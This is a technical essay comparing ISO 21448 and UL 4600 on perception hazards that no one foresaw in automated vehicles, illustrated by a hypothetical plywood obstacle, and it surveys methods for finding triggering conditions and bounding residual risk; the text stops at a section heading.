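# Unknown hazards and perception triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and UL 4600

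## The two standards and the object nobody anticipated

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are the two main safety standards for harm that automated vehicles cause by misunderstanding their surroundings when no part has broken. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. UL 4600, from the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories, covers the argument that a vehicle is safe enough to run without human supervision. Both are voluntary industry standards, and both have to deal with hazards that nobody has identified, such as an object on the road that the vehicle's perception system does not recognize. Engineers can search for such hazards before release, use statistics to bound the risk from the ones they have not found, or release the vehicle based on a reasoned safety argument and correct it from experience.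 The two standards combine these approaches in different proportions.

### A car that works and does not brake

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h along a dry city street in daylight. A painted plywood wave about a metre high, part of a stage set, has fallen off a truck and lies across the lane. The camera records it, and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns points from its surface. Both sensors perform as specified. The detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples of objects such as cars, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones. Its training data held nothing like the wave, and it gives none of its classes a score high enough to report. The planner therefore receives a list of objects with nothing in the lane, and correctly computes from that list that the car can continue. The brakes work but get no command, and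 the car hits the wave.

The car in the example functioned as designed, so an engineer who looks for a fault afterwards will not find one. This is why the older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, does not cover the case. ISO 26262 deals with *functional safety*, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines malfunctioning behavior as a failure or unintended behavior with respect to the design intent. They argue that this implicitly assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. ISO (2022) confirms this reading in the introduction to ISO 21448, writing that the ISO 26262 series takes the safety of the intended functionality as given and addresses deviations from it.

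Leaving such objects out of the training data could itself be considered a design fault. ISO 21448 anticipates this objection and does not quite reject it, but says that the measures against gaps of this kind differ from the measures against faults and complement them. That seems right for the plywood wave. A backup processor running a second copy of the same detector would miss the same object, and a memory check would find the memory intact.

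This division of labor seems likely to last. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, and on 14 October 2026 it opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The draft's scope still covers malfunctioning behavior and excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems.

### How the standards came to cover the case

ISO published the first SOTIF document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional document, and has since withdrawn it. According to the American National Standards Institute's catalogue, it was mainly intended for emergency systems, such as automatic braking, and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2. Developers could also consider it for higher levels, with a warning that additional measures might be necessary.

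The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering society, and describe how the driver and the system divide the driving. At level 1, they share the steering and the control of speed. At level 2, the system does both, but the driver must watch the road. A level 3 system also monitors the road, but a user must be ready to take over. A level 4 system needs no such user because it can bring the car to a safer state by itself, but it operates only under specified conditions. A level 5 system has no such limits. The car in the example is level 4. A level 2 car might miss the wave in the same way, but an attentive driver would then brake.

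ISO 21448 replaced the provisional document in June 2022 and applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5. It also gained a clause on the operation phase, when customers are already using the function. In the introduction, ISO gives examples of what can make a fault-free system behave hazardously, starting with an inability to perceive the environment correctly. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. The standard still does not cover faults, cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse of the system.

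UL 4600 began with driverless vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Philip Koopman, then at Edge Case Research, and a panel that included manufacturers, insurers, regulators and academics. The first edition, published on 1 April 2020, sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk (UL, 2020). It governs the contents of a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman is a principal contributor to UL 4600 and a critic of ISO 21448, which is relevant to his comparisons of the two.

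A second edition followed on 15 March 2022, with revised requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking. The third, published on 17 March 2023, extended the scope to autonomous trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the only other change was to add trucking examples, and that the approach to safety stayed the same.

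UL 4600 is strictly limited to operation without human supervision. In an example from UL (2023), a vehicle is designed to give a driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. The standard covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough for a human being. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the scope therefore includes all of automation levels 4 and 5, plus the parts of level 3 that do not involve the driver.

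The two standards both cover driverless cars, but they do not formally compete. Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella under which other standards fit, and its scope allows a safety case to draw on conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A manufacturer can follow ISO 21448 while looking for objects like the plywood wave and use the results as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. The standards differ in what that evidence should establish by the day of release.

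Neither standard had a newer published edition by December 2026. The revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's entry for the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives 3 July 2026 as the start of study on a working draft. At this early stage, the text circulates among committee experts, and the scope statement so far matches the 2022 wording. The ANSI web store still labelled the third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), "most recent" in mid-2026, and there is no sign of a fourth edition or a public draft. In 2021, Koopman expected updates to UL 4600 every year or two, but the third edition is already more than three and a half years old.

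### Harm, hazard and risk

In the ISO standards, *harm* means physical injury or damage to people. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. ISO 21448 traces hazards to the behavior of the whole vehicle, though in everyday speech the hazard would be the object on the road. In the example, the hazardous behavior is driving on without braking, and the plywood wave is the *triggering condition*, the specific condition of a driving scenario that activates a weakness in the system.

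ISO calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency*, which can be either a gap in the specification or a limit in the technology's performance. The example could be either kind. If the developers listed the object types to brake for and left out scenery, the specification was insufficient. ISO's own illustration of this kind is an uncommon road sign that nobody put in the specification, so the system cannot process it appropriately. If the developers instead specified braking for anything taller than 20 centimetres and the detector could not deliver that, its performance was insufficient. Either kind can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

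The classification of a functional insufficiency also depends on whether anything else has to go wrong. In the example, the detector's miss alone keeps the car from braking, so it is a *single-point* functional insufficiency. If the car also had a radar that could trigger the brakes independently, it would fail to brake only if the radar missed the wave too, and the insufficiency would be *multiple-point*.

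*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. UL 4600 replaces harm with *loss*, which also covers damage to property or the environment and injury to animals. If the car damages the stage scenery without hurting anyone, a loss has occurred under UL 4600 but no harm has occurred under ISO 21448. The standards also treat multiple risks differently. Koopman and Widen observe that the automotive industry tends to analyze each hazard separately and to call the vehicle safe once no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 considers the vehicle's overall risk and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks. The risk from scenery like the plywood wave is negligible, as is the risk from each of a thousand other odd objects, but their combined risk may not be.

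*Residual risk* is what remains after the safety measures are in place. FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated mobility, takes this definition from ISO 26262. Neither standard demands that the remainder be zero. ISO requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". That phrase settles very little by itself, so ISO 21448 adds two terms that bring it closer to engineering:

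- An *acceptance criterion* is the level or condition that counts as the absence of unreasonable risk. A developer might derive from traffic statistics that one accident per so many kilometres is reasonable. The criterion can also be qualitative, for example that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.
- A *validation target* is a measurable result that a developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behavior. One criterion may need several targets.

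The acceptance criterion is the level of risk society should tolerate, and the validation target is the result a car must reach in testing. A car can reach its validation target and still violate the acceptance criterion if the test kilometres happened to include no unanticipated objects, such as plywood waves.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a driving system is specified to operate, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Developers can narrow the ODD to exclude difficult conditions, but UL 4600 requires them to address what happens if those conditions occur anyway. A developer who excludes snow, for example, must still argue that the car can end its trip acceptably when snow falls without a forecast, and that this will happen rarely enough where the car is deployed.

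The method is hard to apply to unidentified hazards because someone has to think of a hazard, such as snow, before excluding it. A developer could write a blanket exclusion of "unusual objects", but the car would then have to detect that it had met one, and in the example it did not. Koopman and Widen regard this as a fundamental challenge for machine learning, because a system may fail to recognize that it has met something relevant to safety if its training did not capture the relevant feature.

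### Unrecognized and unforeseen

Discussions of "unknown objects" often conflate two properties that can occur separately. An object is *unrecognized* if the vehicle's perception system misses or misclassifies it, and *unforeseen* if the developers never thought of objects of that kind.

| | Perception recognizes the object | Perception does not recognize the object |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers foresaw it** | A pedestrian in ordinary clothes on a crossing | A road worker in yellow, when the training data held too few people in yellow |
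| **Developers did not foresee it** | A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume, whom the detector correctly reports as a pedestrian | The plywood wave |

The road worker example comes from Koopman and Widen. Any developer knows that people in yellow direct traffic at construction sites, but a detector trained on too few of them might not register such a worker as a person. Koopman and Widen also describe a real case that belongs in the same cell. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus (a long bus with a pivot in the middle), which is a common sight in cities. The robotaxi tracked the front half, ignored the back half although its sensors had detected it, and drove into the back half.

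ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. An *unknown hazardous scenario* is one in which the system would behave hazardously and which its developers have not identified. The plywood wave clearly qualifies. The road worker also qualifies until somebody finds out that the detector misses people in yellow, because developers can know that an object exists without knowing that the system fails on it. The dinosaur costume is unknown but harmless. Some unknown hazardous scenarios therefore involve ordinary objects, and the obvious remedy for these is to test the system on things that people can already list. No such list exists for objects like the plywood wave, so developers must either encounter them in the real world or build a car that responds safely without knowing what they are.

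Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, make a similar distinction on theoretical grounds. They separate the uncertainty of operating in an open world from the uncertainty specific to machine learning, such as whether a dataset covers the relevant inputs or whether small changes in input produce large changes in output. Developers cannot foresee every situation, whatever technology they use, so a car running on handwritten rules would also encounter surprises like the plywood waves. The paper concludes from this that developers can reduce residual risk but never eliminate it. The argument is convincing, but it is conceptual and does not indicate how large the remaining risk is, which is what a decision to release a vehicle depends on.

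Recognition can also be partial. Emergency crews close off a scene with yellow tape, and a perception system might correctly identify the tape as a thin strip of plastic that poses no danger in a collision, yet fail to recognize that it marks a closed area. Koopman and Widen use this as an example of what training can fail to capture, and they report that robotaxis have dragged such tape, and downed power lines, along the street.

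Finally, some scenes contain only familiar objects, but in a new arrangement. The robotaxi company Waymo described one in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US road safety regulator. A vehicle under tow had its rearmost axle steered to one side, so it travelled at a persistent angle to the towing vehicle. Waymo's software could then predict the towed vehicle's motion incorrectly. Among the situations that UL 4600 covers, UL includes a fire scene where a crowd has spilled into the street among hoses, burning debris and dead traffic lights, while injured people call for robotaxis to take them to hospital.

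Cases like these limit what even a long catalogue of objects can achieve, because objects also appear in combination. A hundred kinds of object form 4,950 pairs, and the objects in a pair can be arranged in different ways, such as one towing the other at an angle.

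## How ISO 21448 turns unknown scenarios into known ones

Once somebody has thought of the plywood wave, or driven into it, the developers can reproduce it in a simulator, change the detector and send the update to every car in the fleet. When a human driver learns to watch for fallen scenery, only that driver becomes safer. The benefit to the whole fleet is a strong reason to search for hazards before release.

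Shared causes also make the search for unknown scenarios smaller. There is no obvious limit to the odd objects that can fall off a truck, but a detector misses many of them for the same reason. If it reports only objects that resemble its training classes, a plywood wave, a mattress and a bathtub all expose the same weakness. Engineers who discover this weakness through the mattress may be able to fix it for the wave as well. ISO 21448 encourages this reasoning by having engineers trace each hazard back to a weakness in the system.

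### From the triggering condition to the injury

ISO's model divides a driving system into elements that sense, plan and act. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, the result is an *output insufficiency*: the element passes on wrong or missing information. For the plywood wave, the chain has six steps:

1. The triggering condition is the wave lying in the lane.
2. The functional insufficiency is the detector's inability to report objects unlike those in its training data.
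3. The output insufficiency is a list of objects that shows an empty lane.
4. The hazardous behavior is that the car drives on at 50 km/h without braking.
5. The hazard is a car closing on a solid obstacle at full speed.
6. The harm is an injury, for example to a passenger when the panel breaks through the windscreen.

ISO 21448 adds two factors that contribute to harm but are not its source. For harm to occur, the scenario must contain conditions in which the hazard can hurt someone, and the people involved must fail to control the situation.

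The chain can also break earlier, between the output insufficiency and the hazardous behavior. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car, with a tracker that retains objects the detector has already detected. In this design, eight missed detections in a row are harmless, but the tracker loses the stopped car after the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector's error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the car will crash. The tracker can't help with the plywood wave, because the detector never reported it.

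ISO's own example of a triggering condition involves the opposite error. On a highway, a car's automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard for some seconds. The system's performance insufficiency is its low accuracy or its misclassification. ISO describes the triggering condition as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, which may be more than the sign itself. If the system makes the mistake only when low sun hits the sign on a bend, testing with the same sign at noon will not reveal the problem. Until developers have shown that a suspected circumstance can cause such an error, ISO calls it a *potential* triggering condition.

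### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios relevant to a use case into four numbered areas.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera, found in testing but not yet fixed | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crossing, for whom the car stops |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: the plywood wave | Area 4: the person in the dinosaur costume |

Discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, and a fix moves it on to Area 1. Clause 8 covers the fixes, which include adding a different type of sensor, improving the recognition algorithm, restricting the ODD and handing control to a human. The search also finds many harmless scenarios from Area 4.

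*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis written with the car supplier Bosch, points out that any change to the system or its surroundings can also create new unknown hazardous scenarios. A car whose detector was modified so that it stops for plywood might start braking for clouds of steam, a version of ISO's road sign problem.

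Adee also distinguishes three ways a scenario can be unknown. Developers may know a condition but not how the system responds to it, as with the road worker in yellow. They may be unaware of the condition, as with the wave. Or they may know two conditions separately but not their combined effect, as with dense traffic and partly hidden vehicles. Developers can in principle uncover these effects by systematically testing known conditions together.

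Diagrams of the four areas usually show Area 3 shrinking as work proceeds, which is easy to misread. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can hurt people.

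The share of Area 3 scenarios that developers fix can differ greatly from the share of risk they remove. Suppose Area 3 contains 1,000 scenarios of equal severity. A car meets each of 10 of them once per 10 million kilometres, and each of the other 990 once per 10 billion kilometres. Finding and fixing the 990 rare scenarios would shrink Area 3 by 99 percent but remove only about 9 percent of the risk, because the 10 common ones account for about 91 percent.

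This partly helps the search for unknown scenarios, because test drives on real roads tend to find common ones first. A simulator that samples all scenarios equally does not, so developers need to know how often scenarios occur in traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to estimate this from the sensor records of production cars. ISO 21448 relies on statistical testing for the scenarios that stay unknown.

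### Working out triggers at a desk

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 covers the search for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), says the clause requires a systematic analysis that uses expert knowledge and can be qualitative or quantitative. The standard suggests methods, but its requirements are only short statements of objectives, which Putze and colleagues consider abstract and sparse.

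The simplest method is to go through a list of factors. Those in the standard's annexes include rain, sleet, hail, fog, fallen snow and dirt on the vehicle. Its introduction also mentions the optical properties of the windshield in front of a camera and the vibration that a badly mounted sensor picks up. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which developers define the ODD, identify triggering conditions that could affect performance, turn them into concrete test scenarios, and pass or fail the system based on the vehicle's behavior.

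In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) followed such a sequence for a test robot with four lidar sensors and an emergency brake. Their base scenario was a dry one-way road with a stationary object at the end. They built a database of potential triggering conditions from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard, at levels of detail from "weather" to "heavy snow". They then asked which part of the robot each relevant condition would affect. Heavy snow might shorten the lidar's range, fog might look like an object and set off the brake, and rain might lengthen the stopping distance.

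The robot brakes when an object comes closer than a minimum distance *d*. The researchers calculate it with an adapted version of a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

Here *v* is the speed, *ρ* the response time, *a* the highest acceleration during that time, and *b* the braking deceleration. With the paper's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. One of the paper's proposed fixes is to adapt the formula's values when it rains.

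In this first round, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added only one condition at a time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify but can hide failures caused by a combination. Suppose the robot does adapt to the weather, and a slippery road cuts its braking to 3 m/s². By the formula, it now needs about 57 metres, which is no problem if the lidar's range is longer. Suppose that on another day, snowfall cuts the lidar's range to 45 metres. That is enough on a dry road, where the robot needs 40 metres. If both happen together, the robot needs 57 metres but the lidar's range is only 45. Listing both conditions will not reveal this failure unless somebody tests them together.

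The standard also adapts older techniques from functional safety, and Adee finds that they fit poorly. Failure mode and effects analysis considers one failure at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise only when two weak elements combine. Cause tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event, but it treats the basic causes as independent and either present or absent. Rain fits neither assumption, because it varies in degree and changes the road surface and the reflections at the same time.

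*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from the vehicle's control structure instead of its components. The analysts draw the controllers, sensors and actuators and the commands that pass between them. For each command, they ask what happens if a controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or not long enough. They then look for ways each of these could happen.

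In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a level 4 vehicle. They analyzed one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviors that could cause it: failing to brake to a stop and steering out of the lane. They found 14 unsafe control actions and set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator. The other 12 led to 103 *loss scenarios*, each describing how an unsafe action could arise and end in a loss. Only 55 of these fell under SOTIF, since the others came from faults such as a failed control unit. They linked the 55 to 18 triggering conditions, including low sun that blinds the sensors.

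Some triggering conditions were each linked to more than 40 of the 55 loss scenarios, so a car that copes with one of them might be safer in dozens of situations. This supports the argument for searching for such conditions. Graubohm and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to broad types, such as "rain" and "wet road", where the standard makes finer distinctions, so their count of 18 does not show how many conditions exist.

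STPA could lead engineers to the plywood wave without anyone having imagined it. They would start from the missing brake command and ask why the controller did not give it. One possible reason is that perception reported an empty lane because the object was outside its training classes. The engineers would then know about the weakness, but not which objects trigger it or how often they appear.

Graubohm and colleagues defend STPA against the charge that it is random brainstorming, arguing that its questions are targeted and its results depend less on the experience and ideas of individual people. But they stress that STPA does not discover hazards. The analysts have to list those at the start, and if they forget a hazardous behavior, the analysis will also miss everything that follows from it. They left open how to check an STPA's thoroughness and whether the method scales, which is an understandable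 doubt when one hazard leads to 103 scenarios.

### Looking for triggers in recorded errors

Desk analysis is limited by what the analysts can think of. Another method is to record a perception system's errors and look for those that the known triggering conditions do not explain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method. The researchers tested it on a car with four roof-mounted lidar sensors, driven mostly on European highways. A neural network detected objects in the lidar data, and the researchers compared its output with labelled boxes that marked where the objects were. They counted a box without a matching detection as a miss.

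Experts first drew a diagram of what they believed caused misses. An object might be partly hidden (occlusion) or partly outside the sensor's view (truncation), or reflections might interfere. Weather could affect the road surface and the lighting, which could in turn affect reflections. The diagram was a *Bayesian network*, in which each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. The researchers filled in the tables using 80 percent of the data and looked for surprises in the remaining 20 percent.

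For example, missing a fully visible car with no reflections would be a surprise if the network assigns that a very low probability. For each object in the test data, the method calculates the share of the training data that was at least as improbable. An object counts as rare if that share is below 5 percent, and the method flags a scene for the experts if more than 5 percent of its objects are rare. On average it flagged 3.68 percent of the test scenes, which is few enough for people to review.

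The experts examined 62 scenes involving misses from the runs with the most flagged scenes. They saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 and could not explain what was unusual in the other 29. The conditions they suggested included dense traffic (20 scenes), vehicle dimensions (20), and cars loaded on a trailer (5). In eight scenes, they suspected that the labels were wrong rather than the detector.

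The researchers then added some of the suggestions to the network to see whether it was surprised less often:

| Change to the network | Change in number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density as a cause of misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density as a cause of reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
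| Highway or city driving as a cause of misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped, moving) as a cause of misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed as a cause of misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

This is real evidence that data can correct experts, who had left traffic density out of their original diagram. It is also a modest discovery, since few engineers would be astonished that crowded roads are hard for a lidar. The more unusual suggestion, cars on a trailer, went untested because the dataset had no labels for it. The city driving result was inconclusive for a similar reason: the data held 199,645 points from highways and 863 from cities. (Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the dataset as around 20,000 instances, which does not fit these counts.)

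Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a third, missing factor might explain the apparent effect of traffic density, and that some flagged scenes may be due to chance. For unrecognized objects, a more important limit is that the case study, according to Adee's thesis, concerned vehicle detection. A plywood wave would have no labelled box, so the comparison would not count the detector's failure to detect it as a miss. The method can therefore find new reasons why a detector misses cars, but it can't find new kinds of objects that the detector misses.

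More recent work uses language and vision models to do part of the experts' job. Much of it looks for *weak slices*, groups of images on which a model performs worse than average, such as pedestrians at dusk. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) searches for weak slices along dimensions that people have chosen in advance and can match to the ODD. Engineers can act on such a slice because they know what it means, but the search misses weaknesses along any other dimension.

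*VISLIX* (2025) removes part of that restriction with a method that finds slices in the output of object detectors without image metadata or a preset list of visual concepts. Language and vision-language models then describe what the images in a slice have in common, and a human expert examines the explanation. *GH-ESD* (2025) automates more of the process. Its method forms hypotheses about a detector's errors, uses a vision-language model to tie them to particular regions of the images, and tests them statistically. The paper also reports that repairing models with these slices significantly improved object detection, which supports the other half of the argument for searching, that developers can fix what they find.

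These tools rely less on a human's list of factors. But they still look for patterns in errors, so someone must first have collected the images and labelled the objects in them.

### Generating scenarios nobody has recorded

Simulation offers a way around the limits of recorded data. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) reviewed the research on generating test scenarios up to the end of 2022. Their search returned 892 articles, of which 159 turned out to be relevant. They sorted the methods into five groups:

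- Data-driven methods reconstruct or vary scenarios from recorded traffic. They are the most common and the most realistic.
- Optimization methods adjust a scenario step by step to make it more dangerous for the system under test.
- Combinational methods divide scenarios into building blocks and combine them systematically.
- Expert-based methods rely on human knowledge, such as traffic rules.
- Random methods choose the values by chance, and are rare in the literature.

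Birkemeyer and colleagues derived two requirements for scenarios from ISO 21448. The scenarios should cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues concluded that no existing technique met both requirements. They recommend using optimization and combination together, because optimization is good at finding dangerous scenarios but can get stuck in one region of the scenario space, while combination explores the space more evenly but does not search specifically for dangerous scenarios.

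The reviewers also looked for things the automated methods had left out. Even the methods that addressed the road, its equipment, temporary changes, moving objects and weather all had gaps. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow, which are all much more ordinary than a plywood wave. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the reviewers say that full coverage of the real world is impossible. They do consider it possible to cover a limited ODD, which is what a level 4 service has.

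Generative models may widen the range of scenarios. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to create road scenes under various environmental conditions that might confuse an object detector. The detector missed objects, misclassified them or reported objects that were not there in 6.58 percent of the images. Some images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, so a failure might result from a flaw in the picture. To address this concern, the paper compares 76 generated images with the original photo of a car. The images that caused failures did not differ from the photo significantly more than the others did. However, 5 failures in 76 images would give a rate of 6.58 percent. If the comparison included only 5 failures, it is too small to rule out image flaws as the cause.

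*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses language models for more of the process. One model reads the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, then writes a scenario. A second model critiques the scenario, the first revises it, and a simulator runs the result. If the scenario comes close to a failure, the framework generates similar ones; otherwise it tries something new. Finally, it groups the results to identify the system's weaknesses and their triggering conditions. The framework runs on a laptop, and the paper reports that it found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods.

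This approach is an attractive way to find scenarios that engineers would not imagine, because a language model is trained on far more accounts of odd events than any team has read. It could plausibly produce a scenario with stage scenery on a road. So far, though, the framework tests whether a system can navigate around obstacles, not whether a camera or a lidar would recognize them. To test perception of the plywood wave, developers would also need a digital model of the wave and a simulation of how laser pulses and light reflect from painted wood. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues say that realistic sensor models are highly complex to build and need a lot of computing power.

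### What counts as hazardous

Each of these searches needs a way to tell a hazardous scenario from a harmless one. ISO 21448 makes this harder than it should be because it never defines *hazardous behavior*. Putze and colleagues traced how this omission affects the standard's other terms. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behavior, and it defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies as things that contribute to hazardous behavior. Only the standard's diagrams explain hazardous behavior itself, and their explanation is circular because they show it as the result of triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies and as something that leads to a hazard. The definition of SOTIF also relies on hazards, so Putze and colleagues conclude that even the standard's central term has no clear definition.

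They fix this by starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines without using any of these terms. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for writers of safety standards. Hazardous behavior is behavior of the function that can lead to a hazard. Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies can keep their present definitions, which now build on the definition of harm.

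Putze and colleagues illustrate the repaired chain with a truck that carries sheets of ice on its roof. An automated car behind it can only partly observe the truck's load, so it does not increase its distance. This omission is the hazardous behavior, and the unsuitable distance is the hazard. People can get hurt once the ice starts to slide. The car may also swerve into the next lane when the ice falls if its evasive maneuver is badly specified, and a developer who stops at the first explanation would miss this.

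Because the definition is missing, Graubohm and colleagues had to write their own before they could begin their STPA. Theirs describes a concrete vehicle action, visible from outside as movement, that causes at least one hazard. Birkemeyer and colleagues had no measurable definition to apply, so they used their own expert judgment to decide which scenarios were hazardous. They also found no objective line between known and unknown scenarios, since each manufacturer or testing body may keep its own database of known ones. Two companies could therefore test the same car and report Area 3s of very different sizes without either making a mistake.

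The DLR repair removes the circularity but leaves the line between hazardous and harmless behavior fairly vague. Almost any behavior can lead to harm in some situation, including driving at a normal speed past a parked car. Developers still have to choose a threshold, such as a minimum distance or a maximum impact speed, and justify it with an argument about risk.

### When a search stops finding new triggers

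Suppose developers run a million simulated drives that vary twelve factors, and the last 300,000 reveal no new triggering condition. They have learned that new triggering conditions have become rare within those twelve factors, as far as the simulator is realistic, but nothing about factors they didn't vary. The search may also have stopped finding new conditions because the optimizer is stuck, the simulator doesn't model gravel, or the pass mark is too lenient to register a near miss.

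Adee cites Volvo's report that its system for detecting large animals could not detect kangaroos because they move so irregularly. Developers could have varied the size, color and distance of animals for years, until they rarely discovered anything new, before anyone thought of varying how the animals move. Traffic also changes after a search has ended. Adee gives the example of e-scooters, which were not part of road traffic a decade earlier.

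Adee's more general complaint is that ISO 21448 recommends many search methods but gives no argument that together they are exhaustive. This is fair, but it would apply to any list of methods, since no search can prove that it missed nothing. Statistical methods can estimate how much a search has missed, but only under assumptions about the rarest cases.

Developers can at least test their search for unknown scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest borrowing *mutation testing* from software engineering, in which testers plant errors to see whether their tests catch them. For instance, a team could train a detector without any pictures of motorbikes and give it to colleagues who do not know what is missing. If the colleagues miss this gap, their failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. If they find it, the team has evidence that the search can detect missing classes of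 road user, though a motorbike is much easier to think of than something like a plywood wave.

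## How ISO 21448 bounds the risk that is left by testing

Developers may not need to prove that they have found every unknown hazardous scenario. Suppose test cars drive a very long distance on the streets where the service will run, at the same hours and in the same weather, and nobody gets hurt. The cars will have met mattresses and objects no engineer has imagined about as often as they will after release. If they had handled such objects badly often enough to matter, the test would probably have produced injuries. The developers still can't name the remaining hazards, but they have an upper bound on the rate at which those hazards together cause harm, and an acceptance criterion sets a limit on that rate.

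Life insurers reason similarly when they set premiums from death rates without knowing who will die or of what. The argument doesn't require anyone to imagine the hazards in advance, and it covers odd objects as well as odd combinations of familiar ones. Its main difficulty is the distance the cars have to drive.

### What ISO requires before release

Reichenbächer and colleagues reviewed the 2022 text of ISO 21448 to identify the traffic data it calls for. Developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Clause 11, which covers the unknown scenarios, requires evidence that their residual risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence" and that verification and validation as a whole cover the possible scenarios representatively. The available methods include long-term fleet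 tests, exploratory drives, and varying scenario parameters systematically or at random.

Clause 12 applies just before release. Reviewers examine the results of all earlier activities, and the developers must argue that they have achieved SOTIF. This leads to a recommendation for or against release. ISO's provisional document of 2019 described three possible outcomes. "Acceptance" required sufficient testing in which no potentially hazardous behavior had appeared. If some had appeared, the developers could still get "conditional acceptance" with evidence that the risk was not unreasonable. All other cases led to "rejection".

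An example in the same document shows how much can depend on an assumed frequency. A radar-based emergency brake reacts to a beverage can moving in front of the car. The developers fix every other known problem but leave this one because they assume that moving cans are very rare.

ISO 21448 does not specify how much confidence is "sufficient". Putze and colleagues found the standard's requirements sparse and abstract. They add that it does not require developers to quantify risk in the clauses on hazards and acceptance criteria (Clause 6), triggering conditions (Clause 7) or test strategy (Clause 9). Developers may evaluate all the risks qualitatively, although the standard's examples of acceptance criteria are mostly numerical. The statement about statistics-based testing is in the introductory Clause 4. ISO 21448 therefore supports the statistical argument but does not clearly require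 it.

This vagueness matters more because regulators rely on the standard. Putze and colleagues report that a German regulation on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The EU regulation on automated driving systems also uses the standard's two main terms. It has manufacturers define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, according to DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a guide from the French transport ministry.

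### How far the cars have to drive

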